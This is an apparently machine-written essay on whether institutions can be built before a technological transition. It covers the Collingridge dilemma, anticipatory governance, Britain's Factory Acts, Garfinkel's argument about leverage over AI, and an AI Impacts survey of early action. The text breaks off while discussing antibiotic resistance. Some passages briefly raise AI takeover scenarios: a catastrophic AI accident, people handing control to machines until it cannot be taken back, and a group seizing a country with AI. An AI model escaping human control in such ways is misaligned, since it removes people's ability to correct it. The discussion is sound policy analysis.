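# Foresight and steering: can institutions be built before a technological transition arrives?

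## What foresight and steering mean, and why timing is hard

Attempts to govern a new technology involve foresight, which is seeing a development before it arrives, and steering, which is changing how it turns out. People have described some dangerous technologies years before anyone built them, which in principle gave governments, scientists and companies time to prepare. Historians, lawyers and policy researchers have studied how well such preparation works, and much of the recent writing concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

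Suppose a chemist correctly predicts that in about twelve years firms will sell a cheap tabletop machine that can make almost any small molecule on demand, including medicines and nerve agents. She tells people. Much more has to happen before her knowledge changes the outcome, and most of it does not depend on whether she is right.

Foresight here means a justified belief, held before a development arrives, that is specific enough to act on. This excludes lucky guesses and claims as vague as "chemistry will change everything". Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, uses the word more broadly. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance*, Fuerth (2009) defines it as a capacity to anticipate several alternative futures from weak signals. He contrasts it with vision, a fixed picture of the future that its owner holds with an element of faith. The contrast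 matters for designing institutions because a law that fits only one picture of the future works only if that picture is right.

Steering means moving the outcome of a development in the intended direction, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The comparison is the hardest part to satisfy. For example, a treaty against a weapon that no army wanted doesn't count as steering, because armies would have gone without the weapon anyway. Steering also requires what some writers call leverage, roughly the power to affect something that could still go either way.

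A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to alter how an economy, a society or warfare works. An anticipatory institution is a law, treaty, agency or binding norm set up before the capability or harm it addresses appears. An agency founded after a disaster is not anticipatory, however well it works. Lead time is the interval between the first credible warning and the arrival of the capability or harm. In the chemist's case, it is twelve years.

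### What a warning can contain

A warning can name an event, a date, a mechanism of harm and a remedy, and be right about one but wrong about another. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register. A pandemic did come, so the planners were right about the kind of event, but they were wrong about the mechanism. Their preparations did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, the defining feature of COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) blame this for the failure of the response.

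In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and expects a newly identified mechanism of harm to predict regulatory difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. Even when a factory process is entirely new, its fuel, fumes and waste obey familiar chemistry, so regulators can work out much of the damage beforehand. The contentious cases, such as smog from car exhaust, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, arose when products already in wide use turned out to do harm in a way nobody had known about.

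Predicted dates are often unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues note that expert forecasts about AI differ by orders of magnitude. A warning depends less on a date if it comes with a tripwire. Several AI developers have adopted "if-then commitments", under which they take stated safety measures if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability, whenever that happens. The measures still have to be ready by then, so lead time remains a problem.

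The remedy depends on how the harm would occur. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on the global governance of AI, says bans have a comparatively good record, but that the people drafting one must specify the harm they want to avoid. The chemist's warning is strong in this respect because she can say what the machine would make and how that product would kill, and she can name a specialised cartridge the machine needs to run.

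### From warning to effect

Even if she is right on every point, five other conditions must be met. People with power must believe her, and there must be something they can do that would change the outcome. They must then adopt a rule, and somebody must staff a body to apply it. Finally, that body must enforce the rule and revise it as the technology changes.

**Belief.** Officials may reject a correct forecast or never take it in. The US National Intelligence Council has produced a series of long-range forecasts, unclassified and freely circulated, and some involved hundreds of scholars over several years. Fuerth, who had worked in the White House, judged in 2009 that they had made little impression on executive branch officials. He described the White House as a place of "furious improvisation", where each crisis pushes the longer term aside. Procedure can have the same effect. Britain's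 National Security Risk Assessment, according to Mengesha and colleagues, excludes emerging risks more than two years away, so it would leave out even a sound warning about a risk twelve years away.

Parson separates the knowledge that risk control requires from the capacity to act on it, which combines legal authority, technical competence, administration and political support. Either can be strong while the other is weak. Accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power have complicated causes that analysts struggle to calculate in advance. In Parson's account, regulators have still kept both fairly safe because a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, engineers can build in layers of redundant protection, and almost nobody opposes strict control in principle. Climate change is the reverse case. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and they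 had confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. Parson cautions that when catastrophes are rare, a few decades without one may partly be luck.

The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread across everyone. Opponents of a rule therefore often have more at stake than the people it would protect, and know it sooner. Even when legislatures write a rule, they can define its scope badly. Early attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research were worded so clumsily that later advances fell outside them. Parson classes AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as weakly defined technologies. Each name covers so many different activities that a rule aimed at the name will restrict harmless work and let dangerous work through.

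Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 European AI experts in two rounds in mid-2024. The panel broadly agreed that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the law's scope or technical detail. The panel was small and had hardly anyone from industry, so this is evidence of what policymakers, academics and campaigners believe. A pilot exercise by Mengesha and colleagues has similar implications. They rated government capabilities against a library of AI crises and judged that, in most cases, a state could not deploy the capability in time without earlier preparation. They had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and ask readers to treat the results as tentative.

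**Enforcement and revision.** *Who Can Say No?* (2026), on the control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), describes how an institution can exist but have no effect. A committee may lack influence, staff may routinely bypass a binding policy, and a nominally independent supervisor may be unable to get the information it needs to intervene. The supervisor needs that information while intervention can still change the outcome.

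All five steps must succeed in sequence, so fair odds at each produce poor odds overall. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and real steps are not independent (a government that truly believes a warning is more likely to pay for inspectors). But the example shows how even a correct forecast can be more likely than not to have no effect.

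### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why timing is hard comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology, and Collingridge argued that the two rarely coincide. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify intervening (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow."

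Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but by then the car had become very difficult to change. He called this process entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to the new one until altering it means altering them too, and firms and users come to have a stake in keeping things as they are.

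Collingridge responded to the dilemma by trying to keep change inexpensive, although readers often take it as an argument for better forecasting. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and he thought that people deciding about a new technology act under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He therefore wanted decisions to be corrigible, or easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) quotes the definition. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can eliminate quickly and at little expense.

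In practice this meant preferring many small units to a few large ones, choosing options with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and keeping rival technologies available. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his case studies included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He also used energy supply to illustrate what he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows as forecast, and the planners take this as proof that they were right. But their forecast helped to cause the growth, and the alternatives have gone without investment.

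If Collingridge is right, steering does not require foresight. A society that notices trouble early and can change course easily may steer well without having predicted any particular harm. History partly supports him. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cut their emissions later, and Parson finds this pattern of late but eventually effective control across much of environmental policy. He adds that the pattern holds only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly before the controls arrive.

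Critics have found the answer incomplete. The most damaging objection is Croy's, that corrigibility costs money and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, for the same reason that nobody could have predicted the pollution. Without some idea of how frequent and severe mistakes will be, nobody can tell whether flexibility is worth the money, and a less flexible path may be reasonable when a problem is urgent. Croy notes that prediction comes in degrees and makes a more modest proposal, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge is vague about what "early" and "late" mean, and suspect that his criteria, if applied seriously, could stop new technologies altogether. Genus and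 Stirling, who are largely sympathetic, concede that small reversible steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change that call for fast and broad transformation.

Trial and error does not work when the first mistake may be impossible to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a group that uses moderately advanced AI to take complete control of a country. More powerful AI might later be able to restore the balance of power, but the group would control that too. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once reached.

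Collingridge's argument therefore weakens the claim that foresight is necessary but does not refute it. A society can manage with very little foresight if it can survive and repair its errors. But if some errors would be fatal or permanent, somebody must at least know that in advance, because otherwise there is no reason to stop trying things and fixing them as usual. Knowing that a certain kind of mistake would be permanent takes much less foresight than predicting the mistake, and it may be enough to act on.

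### Anticipatory governance

From the 2000s, work on anticipatory governance tried to get around the dilemma by building the ability to respond before anyone knows exactly what the response will be. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible." He divides it into foresight (working through plausible futures), engagement (involving the public) and integration (bringing social scientists and humanities scholars into the work of natural scientists and engineers).

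The idea developed around US nanotechnology programmes, and Guston responds to critics who objected to that setting. They said that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern easily and that the public knew almost nothing about it. Some also thought that researchers who worked so closely with the laboratories became complicit in the laboratories' overconfidence. Guston concludes that listening to people previously left out may not solve the problem of governing technology, but it can help change technology's direction.

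Fuerth was more concerned with the machinery of government. His version has four components: a foresight system, a network that connects it to policymaking, a feedback system that checks how policies perform against expectations, and an institutional culture open to unwelcome ideas. The network addresses a failure he had seen in Washington, where foresight existed but only occasionally reached decisions. The feedback system is close in spirit to Collingridge's approach because it allows for some policies being wrong.

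The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, turned these ideas into official guidance. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements:

- Guiding values: deciding early which values should shape a technology, and carrying them through from agenda-setting to deployment.
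- Strategic intelligence: scanning for early signs, forecasting and assessing where a technology may lead.
- Stakeholder engagement: bringing in affected groups and the wider public early, without letting vocal vested interests dominate.
- Agile regulation: adapting rules as the technology changes, testing under supervision, and using non-binding tools such as standards and codes of conduct.
- International co-operation: working towards shared standards, because the effects of technology cross borders.

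How a government applies the five elements depends on how mature the technology is. The OECD contrasts quantum computing, whose risks and benefits are still fairly speculative, with synthetic biology, where industrial production has begun. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, apply the elements to AI, with examples such as a public monitor of AI incidents and regulatory "sandboxes" in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. They acknowledge that much more remains to be done.

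The framework is strongest at the start of the five steps from warning to effect. Strategic intelligence and engagement can help people with power to believe a warning, and agile regulation concerns how they write and revise a rule. The framework offers less on who hires the inspectors and what powers they hold, and the experts consulted by Ojanen and colleagues expected success or failure to depend on those questions.

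Related work tries to make institutions depend less on any one forecast. Mengesha and colleagues contrast "predict-then-act" planning with "monitor-and-adapt" planning, which is already used in Dutch flood protection and US defence. In the first, planners rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those that rank highest. In the second, they ask which capabilities would be useful across many different futures and decide in advance which signals should prompt a review. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends arrangements that stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current pace or speeds up.

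### A test of lead time

The following rule of thumb is this report's own and does not come from the literature. An anticipatory institution can be ready in time only if

lead time > time to persuade + time to agree + time to staff and enforce.

Time to persuade runs from the first credible warning until people with the power to act accept it. Time to agree runs from that acceptance until a rule is adopted, and time to staff and enforce runs from adoption until the rule constrains somebody. The test assumes that a means of steering the transition exists.

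In the chemist's case, the lead time is twelve years. Suppose persuading the main governments takes five years. Three firms in three countries make the cartridge, and negotiating a common licensing scheme takes another four. Writing the technical standards, hiring inspectors and carrying out the first inspections takes four more. The scheme therefore starts work after thirteen years, a year after the machine goes on sale. If the firms sell 2,000 machines in that year, the inspectors begin with 2,000 unlicensed machines already in use. If sales double annually, a further year's delay would raise the number to 6,000 and entrench the machines further, because their owners will resist giving them up.

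The governments could close the gap by hiring and training inspectors during the negotiations. If this saved two years, the scheme would be ready in year eleven. They could also lengthen the lead time, for instance by persuading the three firms to delay the cartridge. A better forecast of the date would not help by itself, though it might make persuasion quicker.

In reality the chemist would not know the date. Suppose the machine is equally likely to arrive at any point between year eight and year twenty. A scheme that is ready in year thirteen then has a 7 in 12 chance of being in time, about 58 per cent. If the governments have it ready in year eleven, they raise the chance to 9 in 12, or 75 per cent, without learning anything more about when the machine will come.

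Passing the test doesn't guarantee success. If the chemist had the mechanism wrong, and the machine ran just as well on ordinary laboratory supplies, the inspectors would be in place on time but guarding the wrong component. The harm from being a year late depends on what one machine can do in that year. If the worst it can make is a batch of bad medicine, the governments can recall the machines and compensate the victims, much as Collingridge would have advised. Those remedies won't work if it makes a nerve agent and somebody uses it.

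## The Industrial Revolution: a transition named only after it began

In the chemist's case, somebody knew what was coming and roughly when. British governments had no such warning of the Industrial Revolution, the change from hand production to machines, steam power and factories. It began in Britain around 1760 and spread to continental Europe and the United States by about 1840. Economic historians rank its material effects with those of the adoption of farming. Its best-known institutions, the laws on factory work, came decades after the first mills.

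### What contemporaries noticed

The earliest recorded use of the term "industrial revolution" is in a 1799 letter in which the French envoy Louis-Guillaume Otto wrote that France had joined the race to industrialise. By then British firms had been spinning cotton in water-powered mills for almost thirty years. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote of *la révolution industrielle* in 1837. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, in *Condition of the Working Class in England*, told German readers that steam and cotton machinery had transformed all of civil society, and that people were "only now beginning" to recognise how much this mattered. No English translation appeared until 1887. The historian Arnold Toynbee made the phrase common in English with lectures given in 1881 and published in 1884, more than a century after the transition began.

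Corfield (2014), in *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions*, collected remarks by eighteenth-century observers who could tell that something large was under way but were usually unsure what to call it. The agricultural writer Arthur Young watched mechanised spinning spread from cotton to wool and wrote in 1788 that "a revolution is making". In 1807 the poet Robert Southey, posing as a Spanish traveller, listed the changes in England since 1760: London had doubled in size, canals crossed the island, manufacturing had reached "its utmost point", and the steam engine was nearly as important as the printing press. Corfield points out that even he left out vaccination, population growth, the spread of literacy and the early experiments with electricity.

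Young and Southey saw changes that most people missed, but those changes were already in progress. Neither wrote anything that a minister could have used to prepare for a country of factory towns.

The pace of growth helps to explain why. *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap* (Komlos, 2003) reports revised estimates that put British growth in the late eighteenth century at 0.5 to 1 per cent per person a year, about half the earlier figure. At those rates average income takes 70 to 140 years to double and rises by 5 to 10 per cent in a decade, an increase that a few bad harvests could easily hide. Half a century into the transition, most of British industry still ran on water power, and as late as 1841 the modern sector employed fewer than one worker in five. Corfield contrasts this with political revolutions, which force people to take sides, and Londoners in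 the 1790s could hardly miss the one in France.

### What the economists expected

The best-informed observers of the British economy thought prolonged growth was impossible. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the founders of classical economics, had a good argument for this, which the historian E. A. Wrigley set out in an article for VoxEU. Production needs land, labour and capital. Labour and capital can expand, but the supply of land is fixed, and land provided almost everything manufacturers used. Food, wool, leather and timber came from the land, as did the wood that smelters burned to extract metal from ore. A growing economy therefore had to farm worse land or work the existing land harder. Either way, each extra worker or pound of investment would eventually add less than the one before, until growth stopped.

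Economists call the end point the stationary state. Smith expected both wages and profits to be very low in a country that had reached it, and Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make the condition permanent. Malthus added population to the argument. He claimed that an unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while the food supply grows at best arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4) (Wrigley 2003).

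Wrigley explains their mistake by pointing to coal. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from that year's plant growth, as food for people, fodder for animals or firewood. Coal is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, so burning it freed producers from the limit set by land. At first it supplied only heat, but once the steam engine could turn heat into motion, coal could power almost any kind of production or transport. Wrigley calculates that making iron with charcoal at the level of output normal by the mid-nineteenth century would have required woodland over the whole of Britain.

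Smith and Ricardo could have seen much of this happening, but their theory gave them no reason to think that coal changed the limits on growth. In Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, coal supplied about 11 per cent of all energy in the 1560s, 50 per cent in the first decade of the 1700s and 61 per cent in the 1750s. When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, coal was already the main source of energy, and steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than sixty years. By the 1850s coal's share was 92 per cent, and total energy use was eight times what it had been a century before.

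Wrigley still defends the economists, arguing that they correctly described what had happened in earlier expansions, according to the Times Higher Education review *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*. The reviewer is not convinced that coal explains the outcome, and asks why English society encouraged markets and invention. If the reviewer is right, a correct forecast in 1776 would have required a theory of politics and culture as well as of energy.

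A mistaken forecast can still influence policy. Malthus opposed poor relief because he expected it to increase the population without increasing the food supply, and his arguments helped the politicians who made relief much harsher in 1834.

Ricardo did better on a narrower question. He had believed that machinery benefited every class, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that it could hurt workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose work Knowable Magazine describes, present his willingness to change his mind as a model for policymakers dealing with AI. But mechanisation was already well advanced when he changed it.

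### The Factory Acts

The early cotton mills employed large numbers of children, many of them orphans or paupers whom parish officials had bound to the mill owner as apprentices. In 1784 fever broke out at a mill in Radcliffe, Lancashire, and the local magistrates asked a group of Manchester doctors to investigate. In their report, the doctors criticised the children's long hours. The magistrates then decided to stop apprenticing parish children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. Parliament took much longer to act, as the table shows.

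| Act | Years after the 1784 report | Main rules | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | 18 | Twelve-hour day and no night work for apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | Unpaid visitors chosen by magistrates |
| 1819 | 35 | No children under nine in cotton mills; twelve-hour day up to age sixteen | Magistrates |
| 1833 | 49 | No children under nine in most textile mills; 48-hour week for those under thirteen | Four salaried inspectors |
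| 1844 | 60 | Twelve-hour limit extended to women; guards on dangerous machinery | Inspectors |
| 1847 | 63 | Ten-hour day for women and for anyone under eighteen in textile mills | Inspectors |
| 1867 | 83 | Factory rules extended to many other industries | Inspectors |

The 1802 Act failed mainly because of its scope. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, explains that mill owners evaded it easily because it protected only formally apprenticed children. This gap in protection widened because the industry was moving from water power to steam when Parliament passed the Act. Water-powered mills often stood in remote valleys and had to bring in apprentices, but steam allowed owners to build in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents.

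Robert Owen, who ran cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, began the next campaign. In an 1815 pamphlet, he complained that legislators had treated manufacturing only as a source of national wealth. He argued that the spread of factories was forming a new character in the population and would produce "the most lamentable and permanent evils" unless Parliament intervened. Owen came closer to foresight than Young or Southey did, because he named a mechanism and a remedy. His warning came more than forty years after the first cotton mills, but before most of the industry's growth. British mills used 52 million pounds of raw cotton in 1800 and 588 million in 1850. Parliament passed a weakened version of his proposals in 1819 and again left enforcement to magistrates, some of whom owned mills or had friends who did.

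The 1833 Act created four state inspectors with the power to enter mills and impose rules. They had to cover about 3,000 mills, and at first they could not establish how old a child was, because England and Wales had no civil registration of births until 1837. Doctors certified children's ages from their appearance. But the inspectors sent regular reports to the government, and later Acts drew on what they had learned.

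This was mostly steering without foresight. Parliament responded to visible harm, found that its rule did not work, and tried another. It extended the rules from apprentices to all children in cotton mills and then to other textiles, and it replaced volunteers with paid staff. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, but he wanted mistakes to be quick and cheap to discover, and Parliament took 31 years to get from the first Act to working inspectors. It is also uncertain how much the Acts reduced child labour, since rising incomes and better machines would probably have reduced it to some extent anyway.

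The laws that eventually corrected the mistake did nothing for people who had grown up with damaged lungs or crushed hands during the delay. A girl who started in a mill at the age of eight in 1784 would have been 57 when Parliament created the inspectorate, and her children and some of her grandchildren could have worked in mills before then.

The record on wages is disputed. The economic historian Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the period from about 1790 to 1840, when output per person grew quickly while working-class wages stagnated. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological change, rejects the claim that ordinary workers waited more than half a century to benefit. Komlos considers it an achievement that real wages did not fall further while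 the population was growing so fast. Even if the pause was real, factory inspection would not have ended it, so it should not be blamed on the delay in passing the Acts.

These dates also suggest roughly how early a warning would have been needed. Salaried inspectors came 49 years after the doctors' report. At that pace, a warning was needed by about 1722 to have inspectors ready when Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. A water-powered silk mill was already running in Derby by 1721, so a very perceptive visitor might have imagined what was coming. But Parliament would surely have taken longer to persuade with one silk mill as evidence than with a fever among hundreds of children.

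### Garfinkel's Englishman

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, given to the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), Ben Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who knew industrialisation was coming, wanted it to go well, and hoped to have a lasting, predictable effect on today's world. Garfinkel doubted that the man could have done much.

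The talk was about AI, and the Englishman is a counterexample to an argument that Garfinkel thought many in the audience found persuasive. It has three premises:

1. Effects that carry forward to future generations matter more than effects on the present alone.
2. Technology is likely to make the future very different from the present.
3. AI is likely to be among the technologies that change it most.

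Garfinkel largely accepted the premises of the argument that working on AI gives a person a great deal of influence over the future, but denied that the conclusion follows. Electricity, steel, the wheel and the steam engine all transformed the world, but it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early in the development of these technologies to have a lasting and predictably good effect.

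The missing premise concerns leverage. A person has leverage over a development only if they can affect something that could go either way, the result will last, and they can tell beforehand whether it will be good or bad. A technology can be enormously important and offer no leverage, because its main effects would happen whatever anyone did, or because nobody could know which changes would be good. Garfinkel allows that long-term importance may be necessary for leverage, but it isn't sufficient.

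The talk does not examine the particular reforms that a reformer in 1780 could have pursued, such as restricting child labour. That reform meets two of the three conditions, because Parliament could have acted sooner, as the Lancashire magistrates did, and anyone could have judged that shorter hours would be good for children. But industrial countries went on to restrict child labour anyway, so acting thirty years earlier would have spared a great many people while changing little about the present. It therefore does not count as leverage by Garfinkel's standard, which looks more than two centuries ahead. That standard would be a strange one for a government to apply, since sparing two generations of children is reason enough to pass a law.

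Patents offered less scope for steering. In 1775 Parliament extended James Watt's patent on his steam engine until 1800. Refusing might have let rivals improve the engine sooner, or it might have discouraged Watt and his partner from developing it. Nobody in 1775 could have been confident which would happen, and the effect would have been small once the patent expired and anyone could copy the design.

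Slavery is the hardest case for Garfinkel's argument. British mills came to depend on cotton that enslaved people grew in the American South. The cotton gin, invented in 1793 to separate the fibre from the seeds, made cotton profitable across much of the region, and the enslaved population of the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. Anyone who foresaw the demand from the mills would have had a strong reason to press for restrictions before the planters grew rich and powerful. An opportunity came in 1787, when the drafters of the US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Garfinkel himself mentions the design of the Constitution as a decision whose effects have lasted for centuries. Quakers and others were already condemning slavery, so people could tell that it should be restricted without waiting to see the results.

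It is less clear whether the outcome could have been different. The southern states might have refused to join a union that restricted slavery, and an Englishman had no vote at the convention. But the claim that he could have done nothing useful is too strong. He had at least one plausible target in the British slave trade, which Parliament abolished in 1807, and he could have joined the campaign against it without knowing anything about factories. His moral views would have drawn him to it more than his knowledge of industry, although with that knowledge he would have foreseen that the problem was about to grow.

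Wrigley suggests that burning coal and other fossil fuels may yet put the gains of industrialisation in doubt. Climate warming may turn out to be the transition's most lasting effect, and no one in 1780 had the science to predict it.

### Whether lock-in makes some transitions different

The Englishman's difficulty was partly that later generations could revise almost anything he achieved. Early action could matter far more if a transition produced lock-in, making some choices very hard to reverse. Garfinkel considered this possibility for AI in 2018 and was doubtful. Apart from the major religions, he could find few choices that had lasted for many centuries, and even fewer whose value people could have judged at the time. Even someone with the power to make one feature of the world permanent would have to guess whether it would still be good after everything else had changed. He thought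 it fairly unlikely that anyone would make truly irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was rapid.

Garfinkel looked at two other ways in which AI might have permanent effects. AI might destabilise relations between great powers, but a medium-sized war would probably not change the distant future, and hardly anyone had studied how likely a larger one was. Accidents with very capable systems might also do permanent damage. He found the published arguments for this thin, since they relied on thought experiments and on the assumption that one system would suddenly become far more capable than all the others. In a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he again discussed political instability, lock-in and the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

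Others replied that AI differs from steam in ways that matter for leverage. One commenter on the published talk argued that an AI accident might kill everyone, which no steam engine accident could have done, and that safety research could make this less likely. Another pointed out that there is only one good shape for a wheel, but there may be many ways to build powerful AI. If firms and users find it hard to switch, an early choice between designs could persist. If the first commenter's premise is true, all three parts of leverage are present, since extinction is permanent, plainly bad and, on this view, avoidable. The second commenter's point establishes only that the outcome could go more than one way, and it is still unclear whether anyone could tell beforehand which design would be better.

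When an audience member pressed the same point, Garfinkel partly agreed. He found it fairly plausible that, over a long enough period, people would keep handing responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. But if the handover took a thousand years, work done today would have little influence on how it went. He said he was not very confident about this.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) argues that technologies with many uses usually transform societies gradually and unevenly because of various frictions. It adds that AI could bring unusually profound change if it replaces human labour in most kinds of work. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) likewise expects the full economic effects of AI to take time and to depend partly on policy. A slow transition would let legislators proceed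 as Parliament did with the factories, passing a flawed law and then better ones. But Parliament needed half a century to pass a law enforced by inspectors, and a transition that took ten or twenty years would be over before a similar process had produced an effective law.

Despite these doubts, Garfinkel did not advise people to leave the field. He knew of no cause that offered a reliable way to improve the distant future, and he ranked AI safety and governance well above most alternatives because they at least had plausible ways to do so. He also thought they were badly neglected, estimating that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on them with the very long term in mind. In 2018 he was reluctant to recommend any substantial policy to governments, but he suggested that they build their own expertise and talk more with the private sector, which they could do without knowing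 which rules they would eventually need.

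## How often people have acted on a new danger a decade ahead

AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, has looked for real people in the position of Garfinkel's imaginary Englishman. It wanted examples of prescient actions, meaning specific efforts against a severe, new problem, made long in advance and with little feedback on whether they were working. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) set the threshold for "long in advance" at fifteen years. The group asked whether such efforts were rare, or whether people made them but they tended to fail. It thought that much work on AI risk fitted the description, so if most earlier efforts had failed, that would be a reason for pessimism.

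### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) lowered the threshold to a decade and covered 20 leads, gathered from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty for promising suggestions. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each lead, scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. He found no clear example of a prescient action.

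A high score on any criterion means that the people involved faced the harder version of the task, so a high feedback score means that little feedback was available. The table gives the weights and shows how one score is calculated for an imaginary case in which people acted ten years ahead. The 7.1 is the survey's value for a ten-year lead, and the other scores are invented.

| Criterion | What a high score means | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
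|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before the threat | 20 | 7.1 | 142 |
| Feedback | They could learn little from trial and error | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Complexity | The remedy depended on a complicated prediction | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Novelty | Earlier problems offered no ready solution | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Scientific concern | Few scientists shared the worry | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Specificity | The remedy was useful for little else | 2 | 7 | 14 |
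| Severity | The threat mattered globally | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | | 44 | | 273 |

The composite score is 273 ÷ 44, or 6.20. It depends mostly on years in advance and feedback, which account for 30 of the 44 points of weight. If the same people had received almost no feedback and scored 9 on that criterion, the composite would be 7.34, higher than any real case in the survey. If they had acted only when the threat arrived, they would have scored 2.75 for years in advance, and the composite would be 4.23.

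Korzekwa also scored two cases that earlier researchers had studied in depth. The physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret before anyone had built a bomb, scored 7.24. The 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA scored 5.70. Among the new cases, antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, and the Year 2000 computer bug scored 5.76. England's nineteenth-century reforms in response to industrialisation scored only 3.89, because the reformers were reacting to a problem that already existed.

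The order of the cases is not very reliable. Korzekwa gave each score a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate, and on average the high estimate was 80 per cent above the low one. More than half the cases had a high estimate above Szilard's best guess, and all but four had a low estimate below Asilomar's best guess. He could not find enough information to score one lead. There are also small slips, such as Asilomar's score being 5.6 in the text and 5.70 in the table.

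AI Impacts found that people had more feedback than it expected. The average feedback score was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Officials preparing New Orleans for a storm like Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss planners who fortified the Alps could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts offers two interpretations. Feedback may be abundant in most situations, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect to get some too. Or AI risk may be a rare exception, as some researchers argue, because people would have to control a very powerful system correctly at the first attempt.

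The survey cannot settle which is right. Hurricanes and wars recur, and people were likely to learn from earlier ones, so these events are poor evidence about a danger that might arrive only once.

### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1945. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), he warned that people might one day buy the drug in shops and take too little of it. He illustrated the moral "If you use penicillin, use enough" with the story of a Mr X, who treats his own sore throat with a dose too weak to kill the bacteria. The surviving bacteria are resistant, and Mr X passes them to his wife. She develops pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works against them.

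Researchers had already documented penicillin-resistant bacteria when Fleming spoke. AI Impacts ranked the case so highly partly because it mistakenly believed that he spoke more than 20 years before anyone had done so. Fleming himself told his audience that resistance had already "occasionally happened in the body". Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini (2026) trace the evidence back further in *The Silent Pandemic*. In 1940 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain identified bacteria with an enzyme that inactivates penicillin, and in 1942 two researchers in Boston documented resistant staphylococci in hospital patients. From 1937, doctors had also seen gonorrhoea become resistant to an older group of drugs, the sulphonamides, which by 1944 were failing in more than 30 per cent of cases.

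The mistake affects the criterion with the largest weight. If Korzekwa entered a lead of twenty years, which scores 9.6 in the survey, and the correct lead was zero, the composite score would fall from 7.11 to about 4.0, near the bottom of the list.

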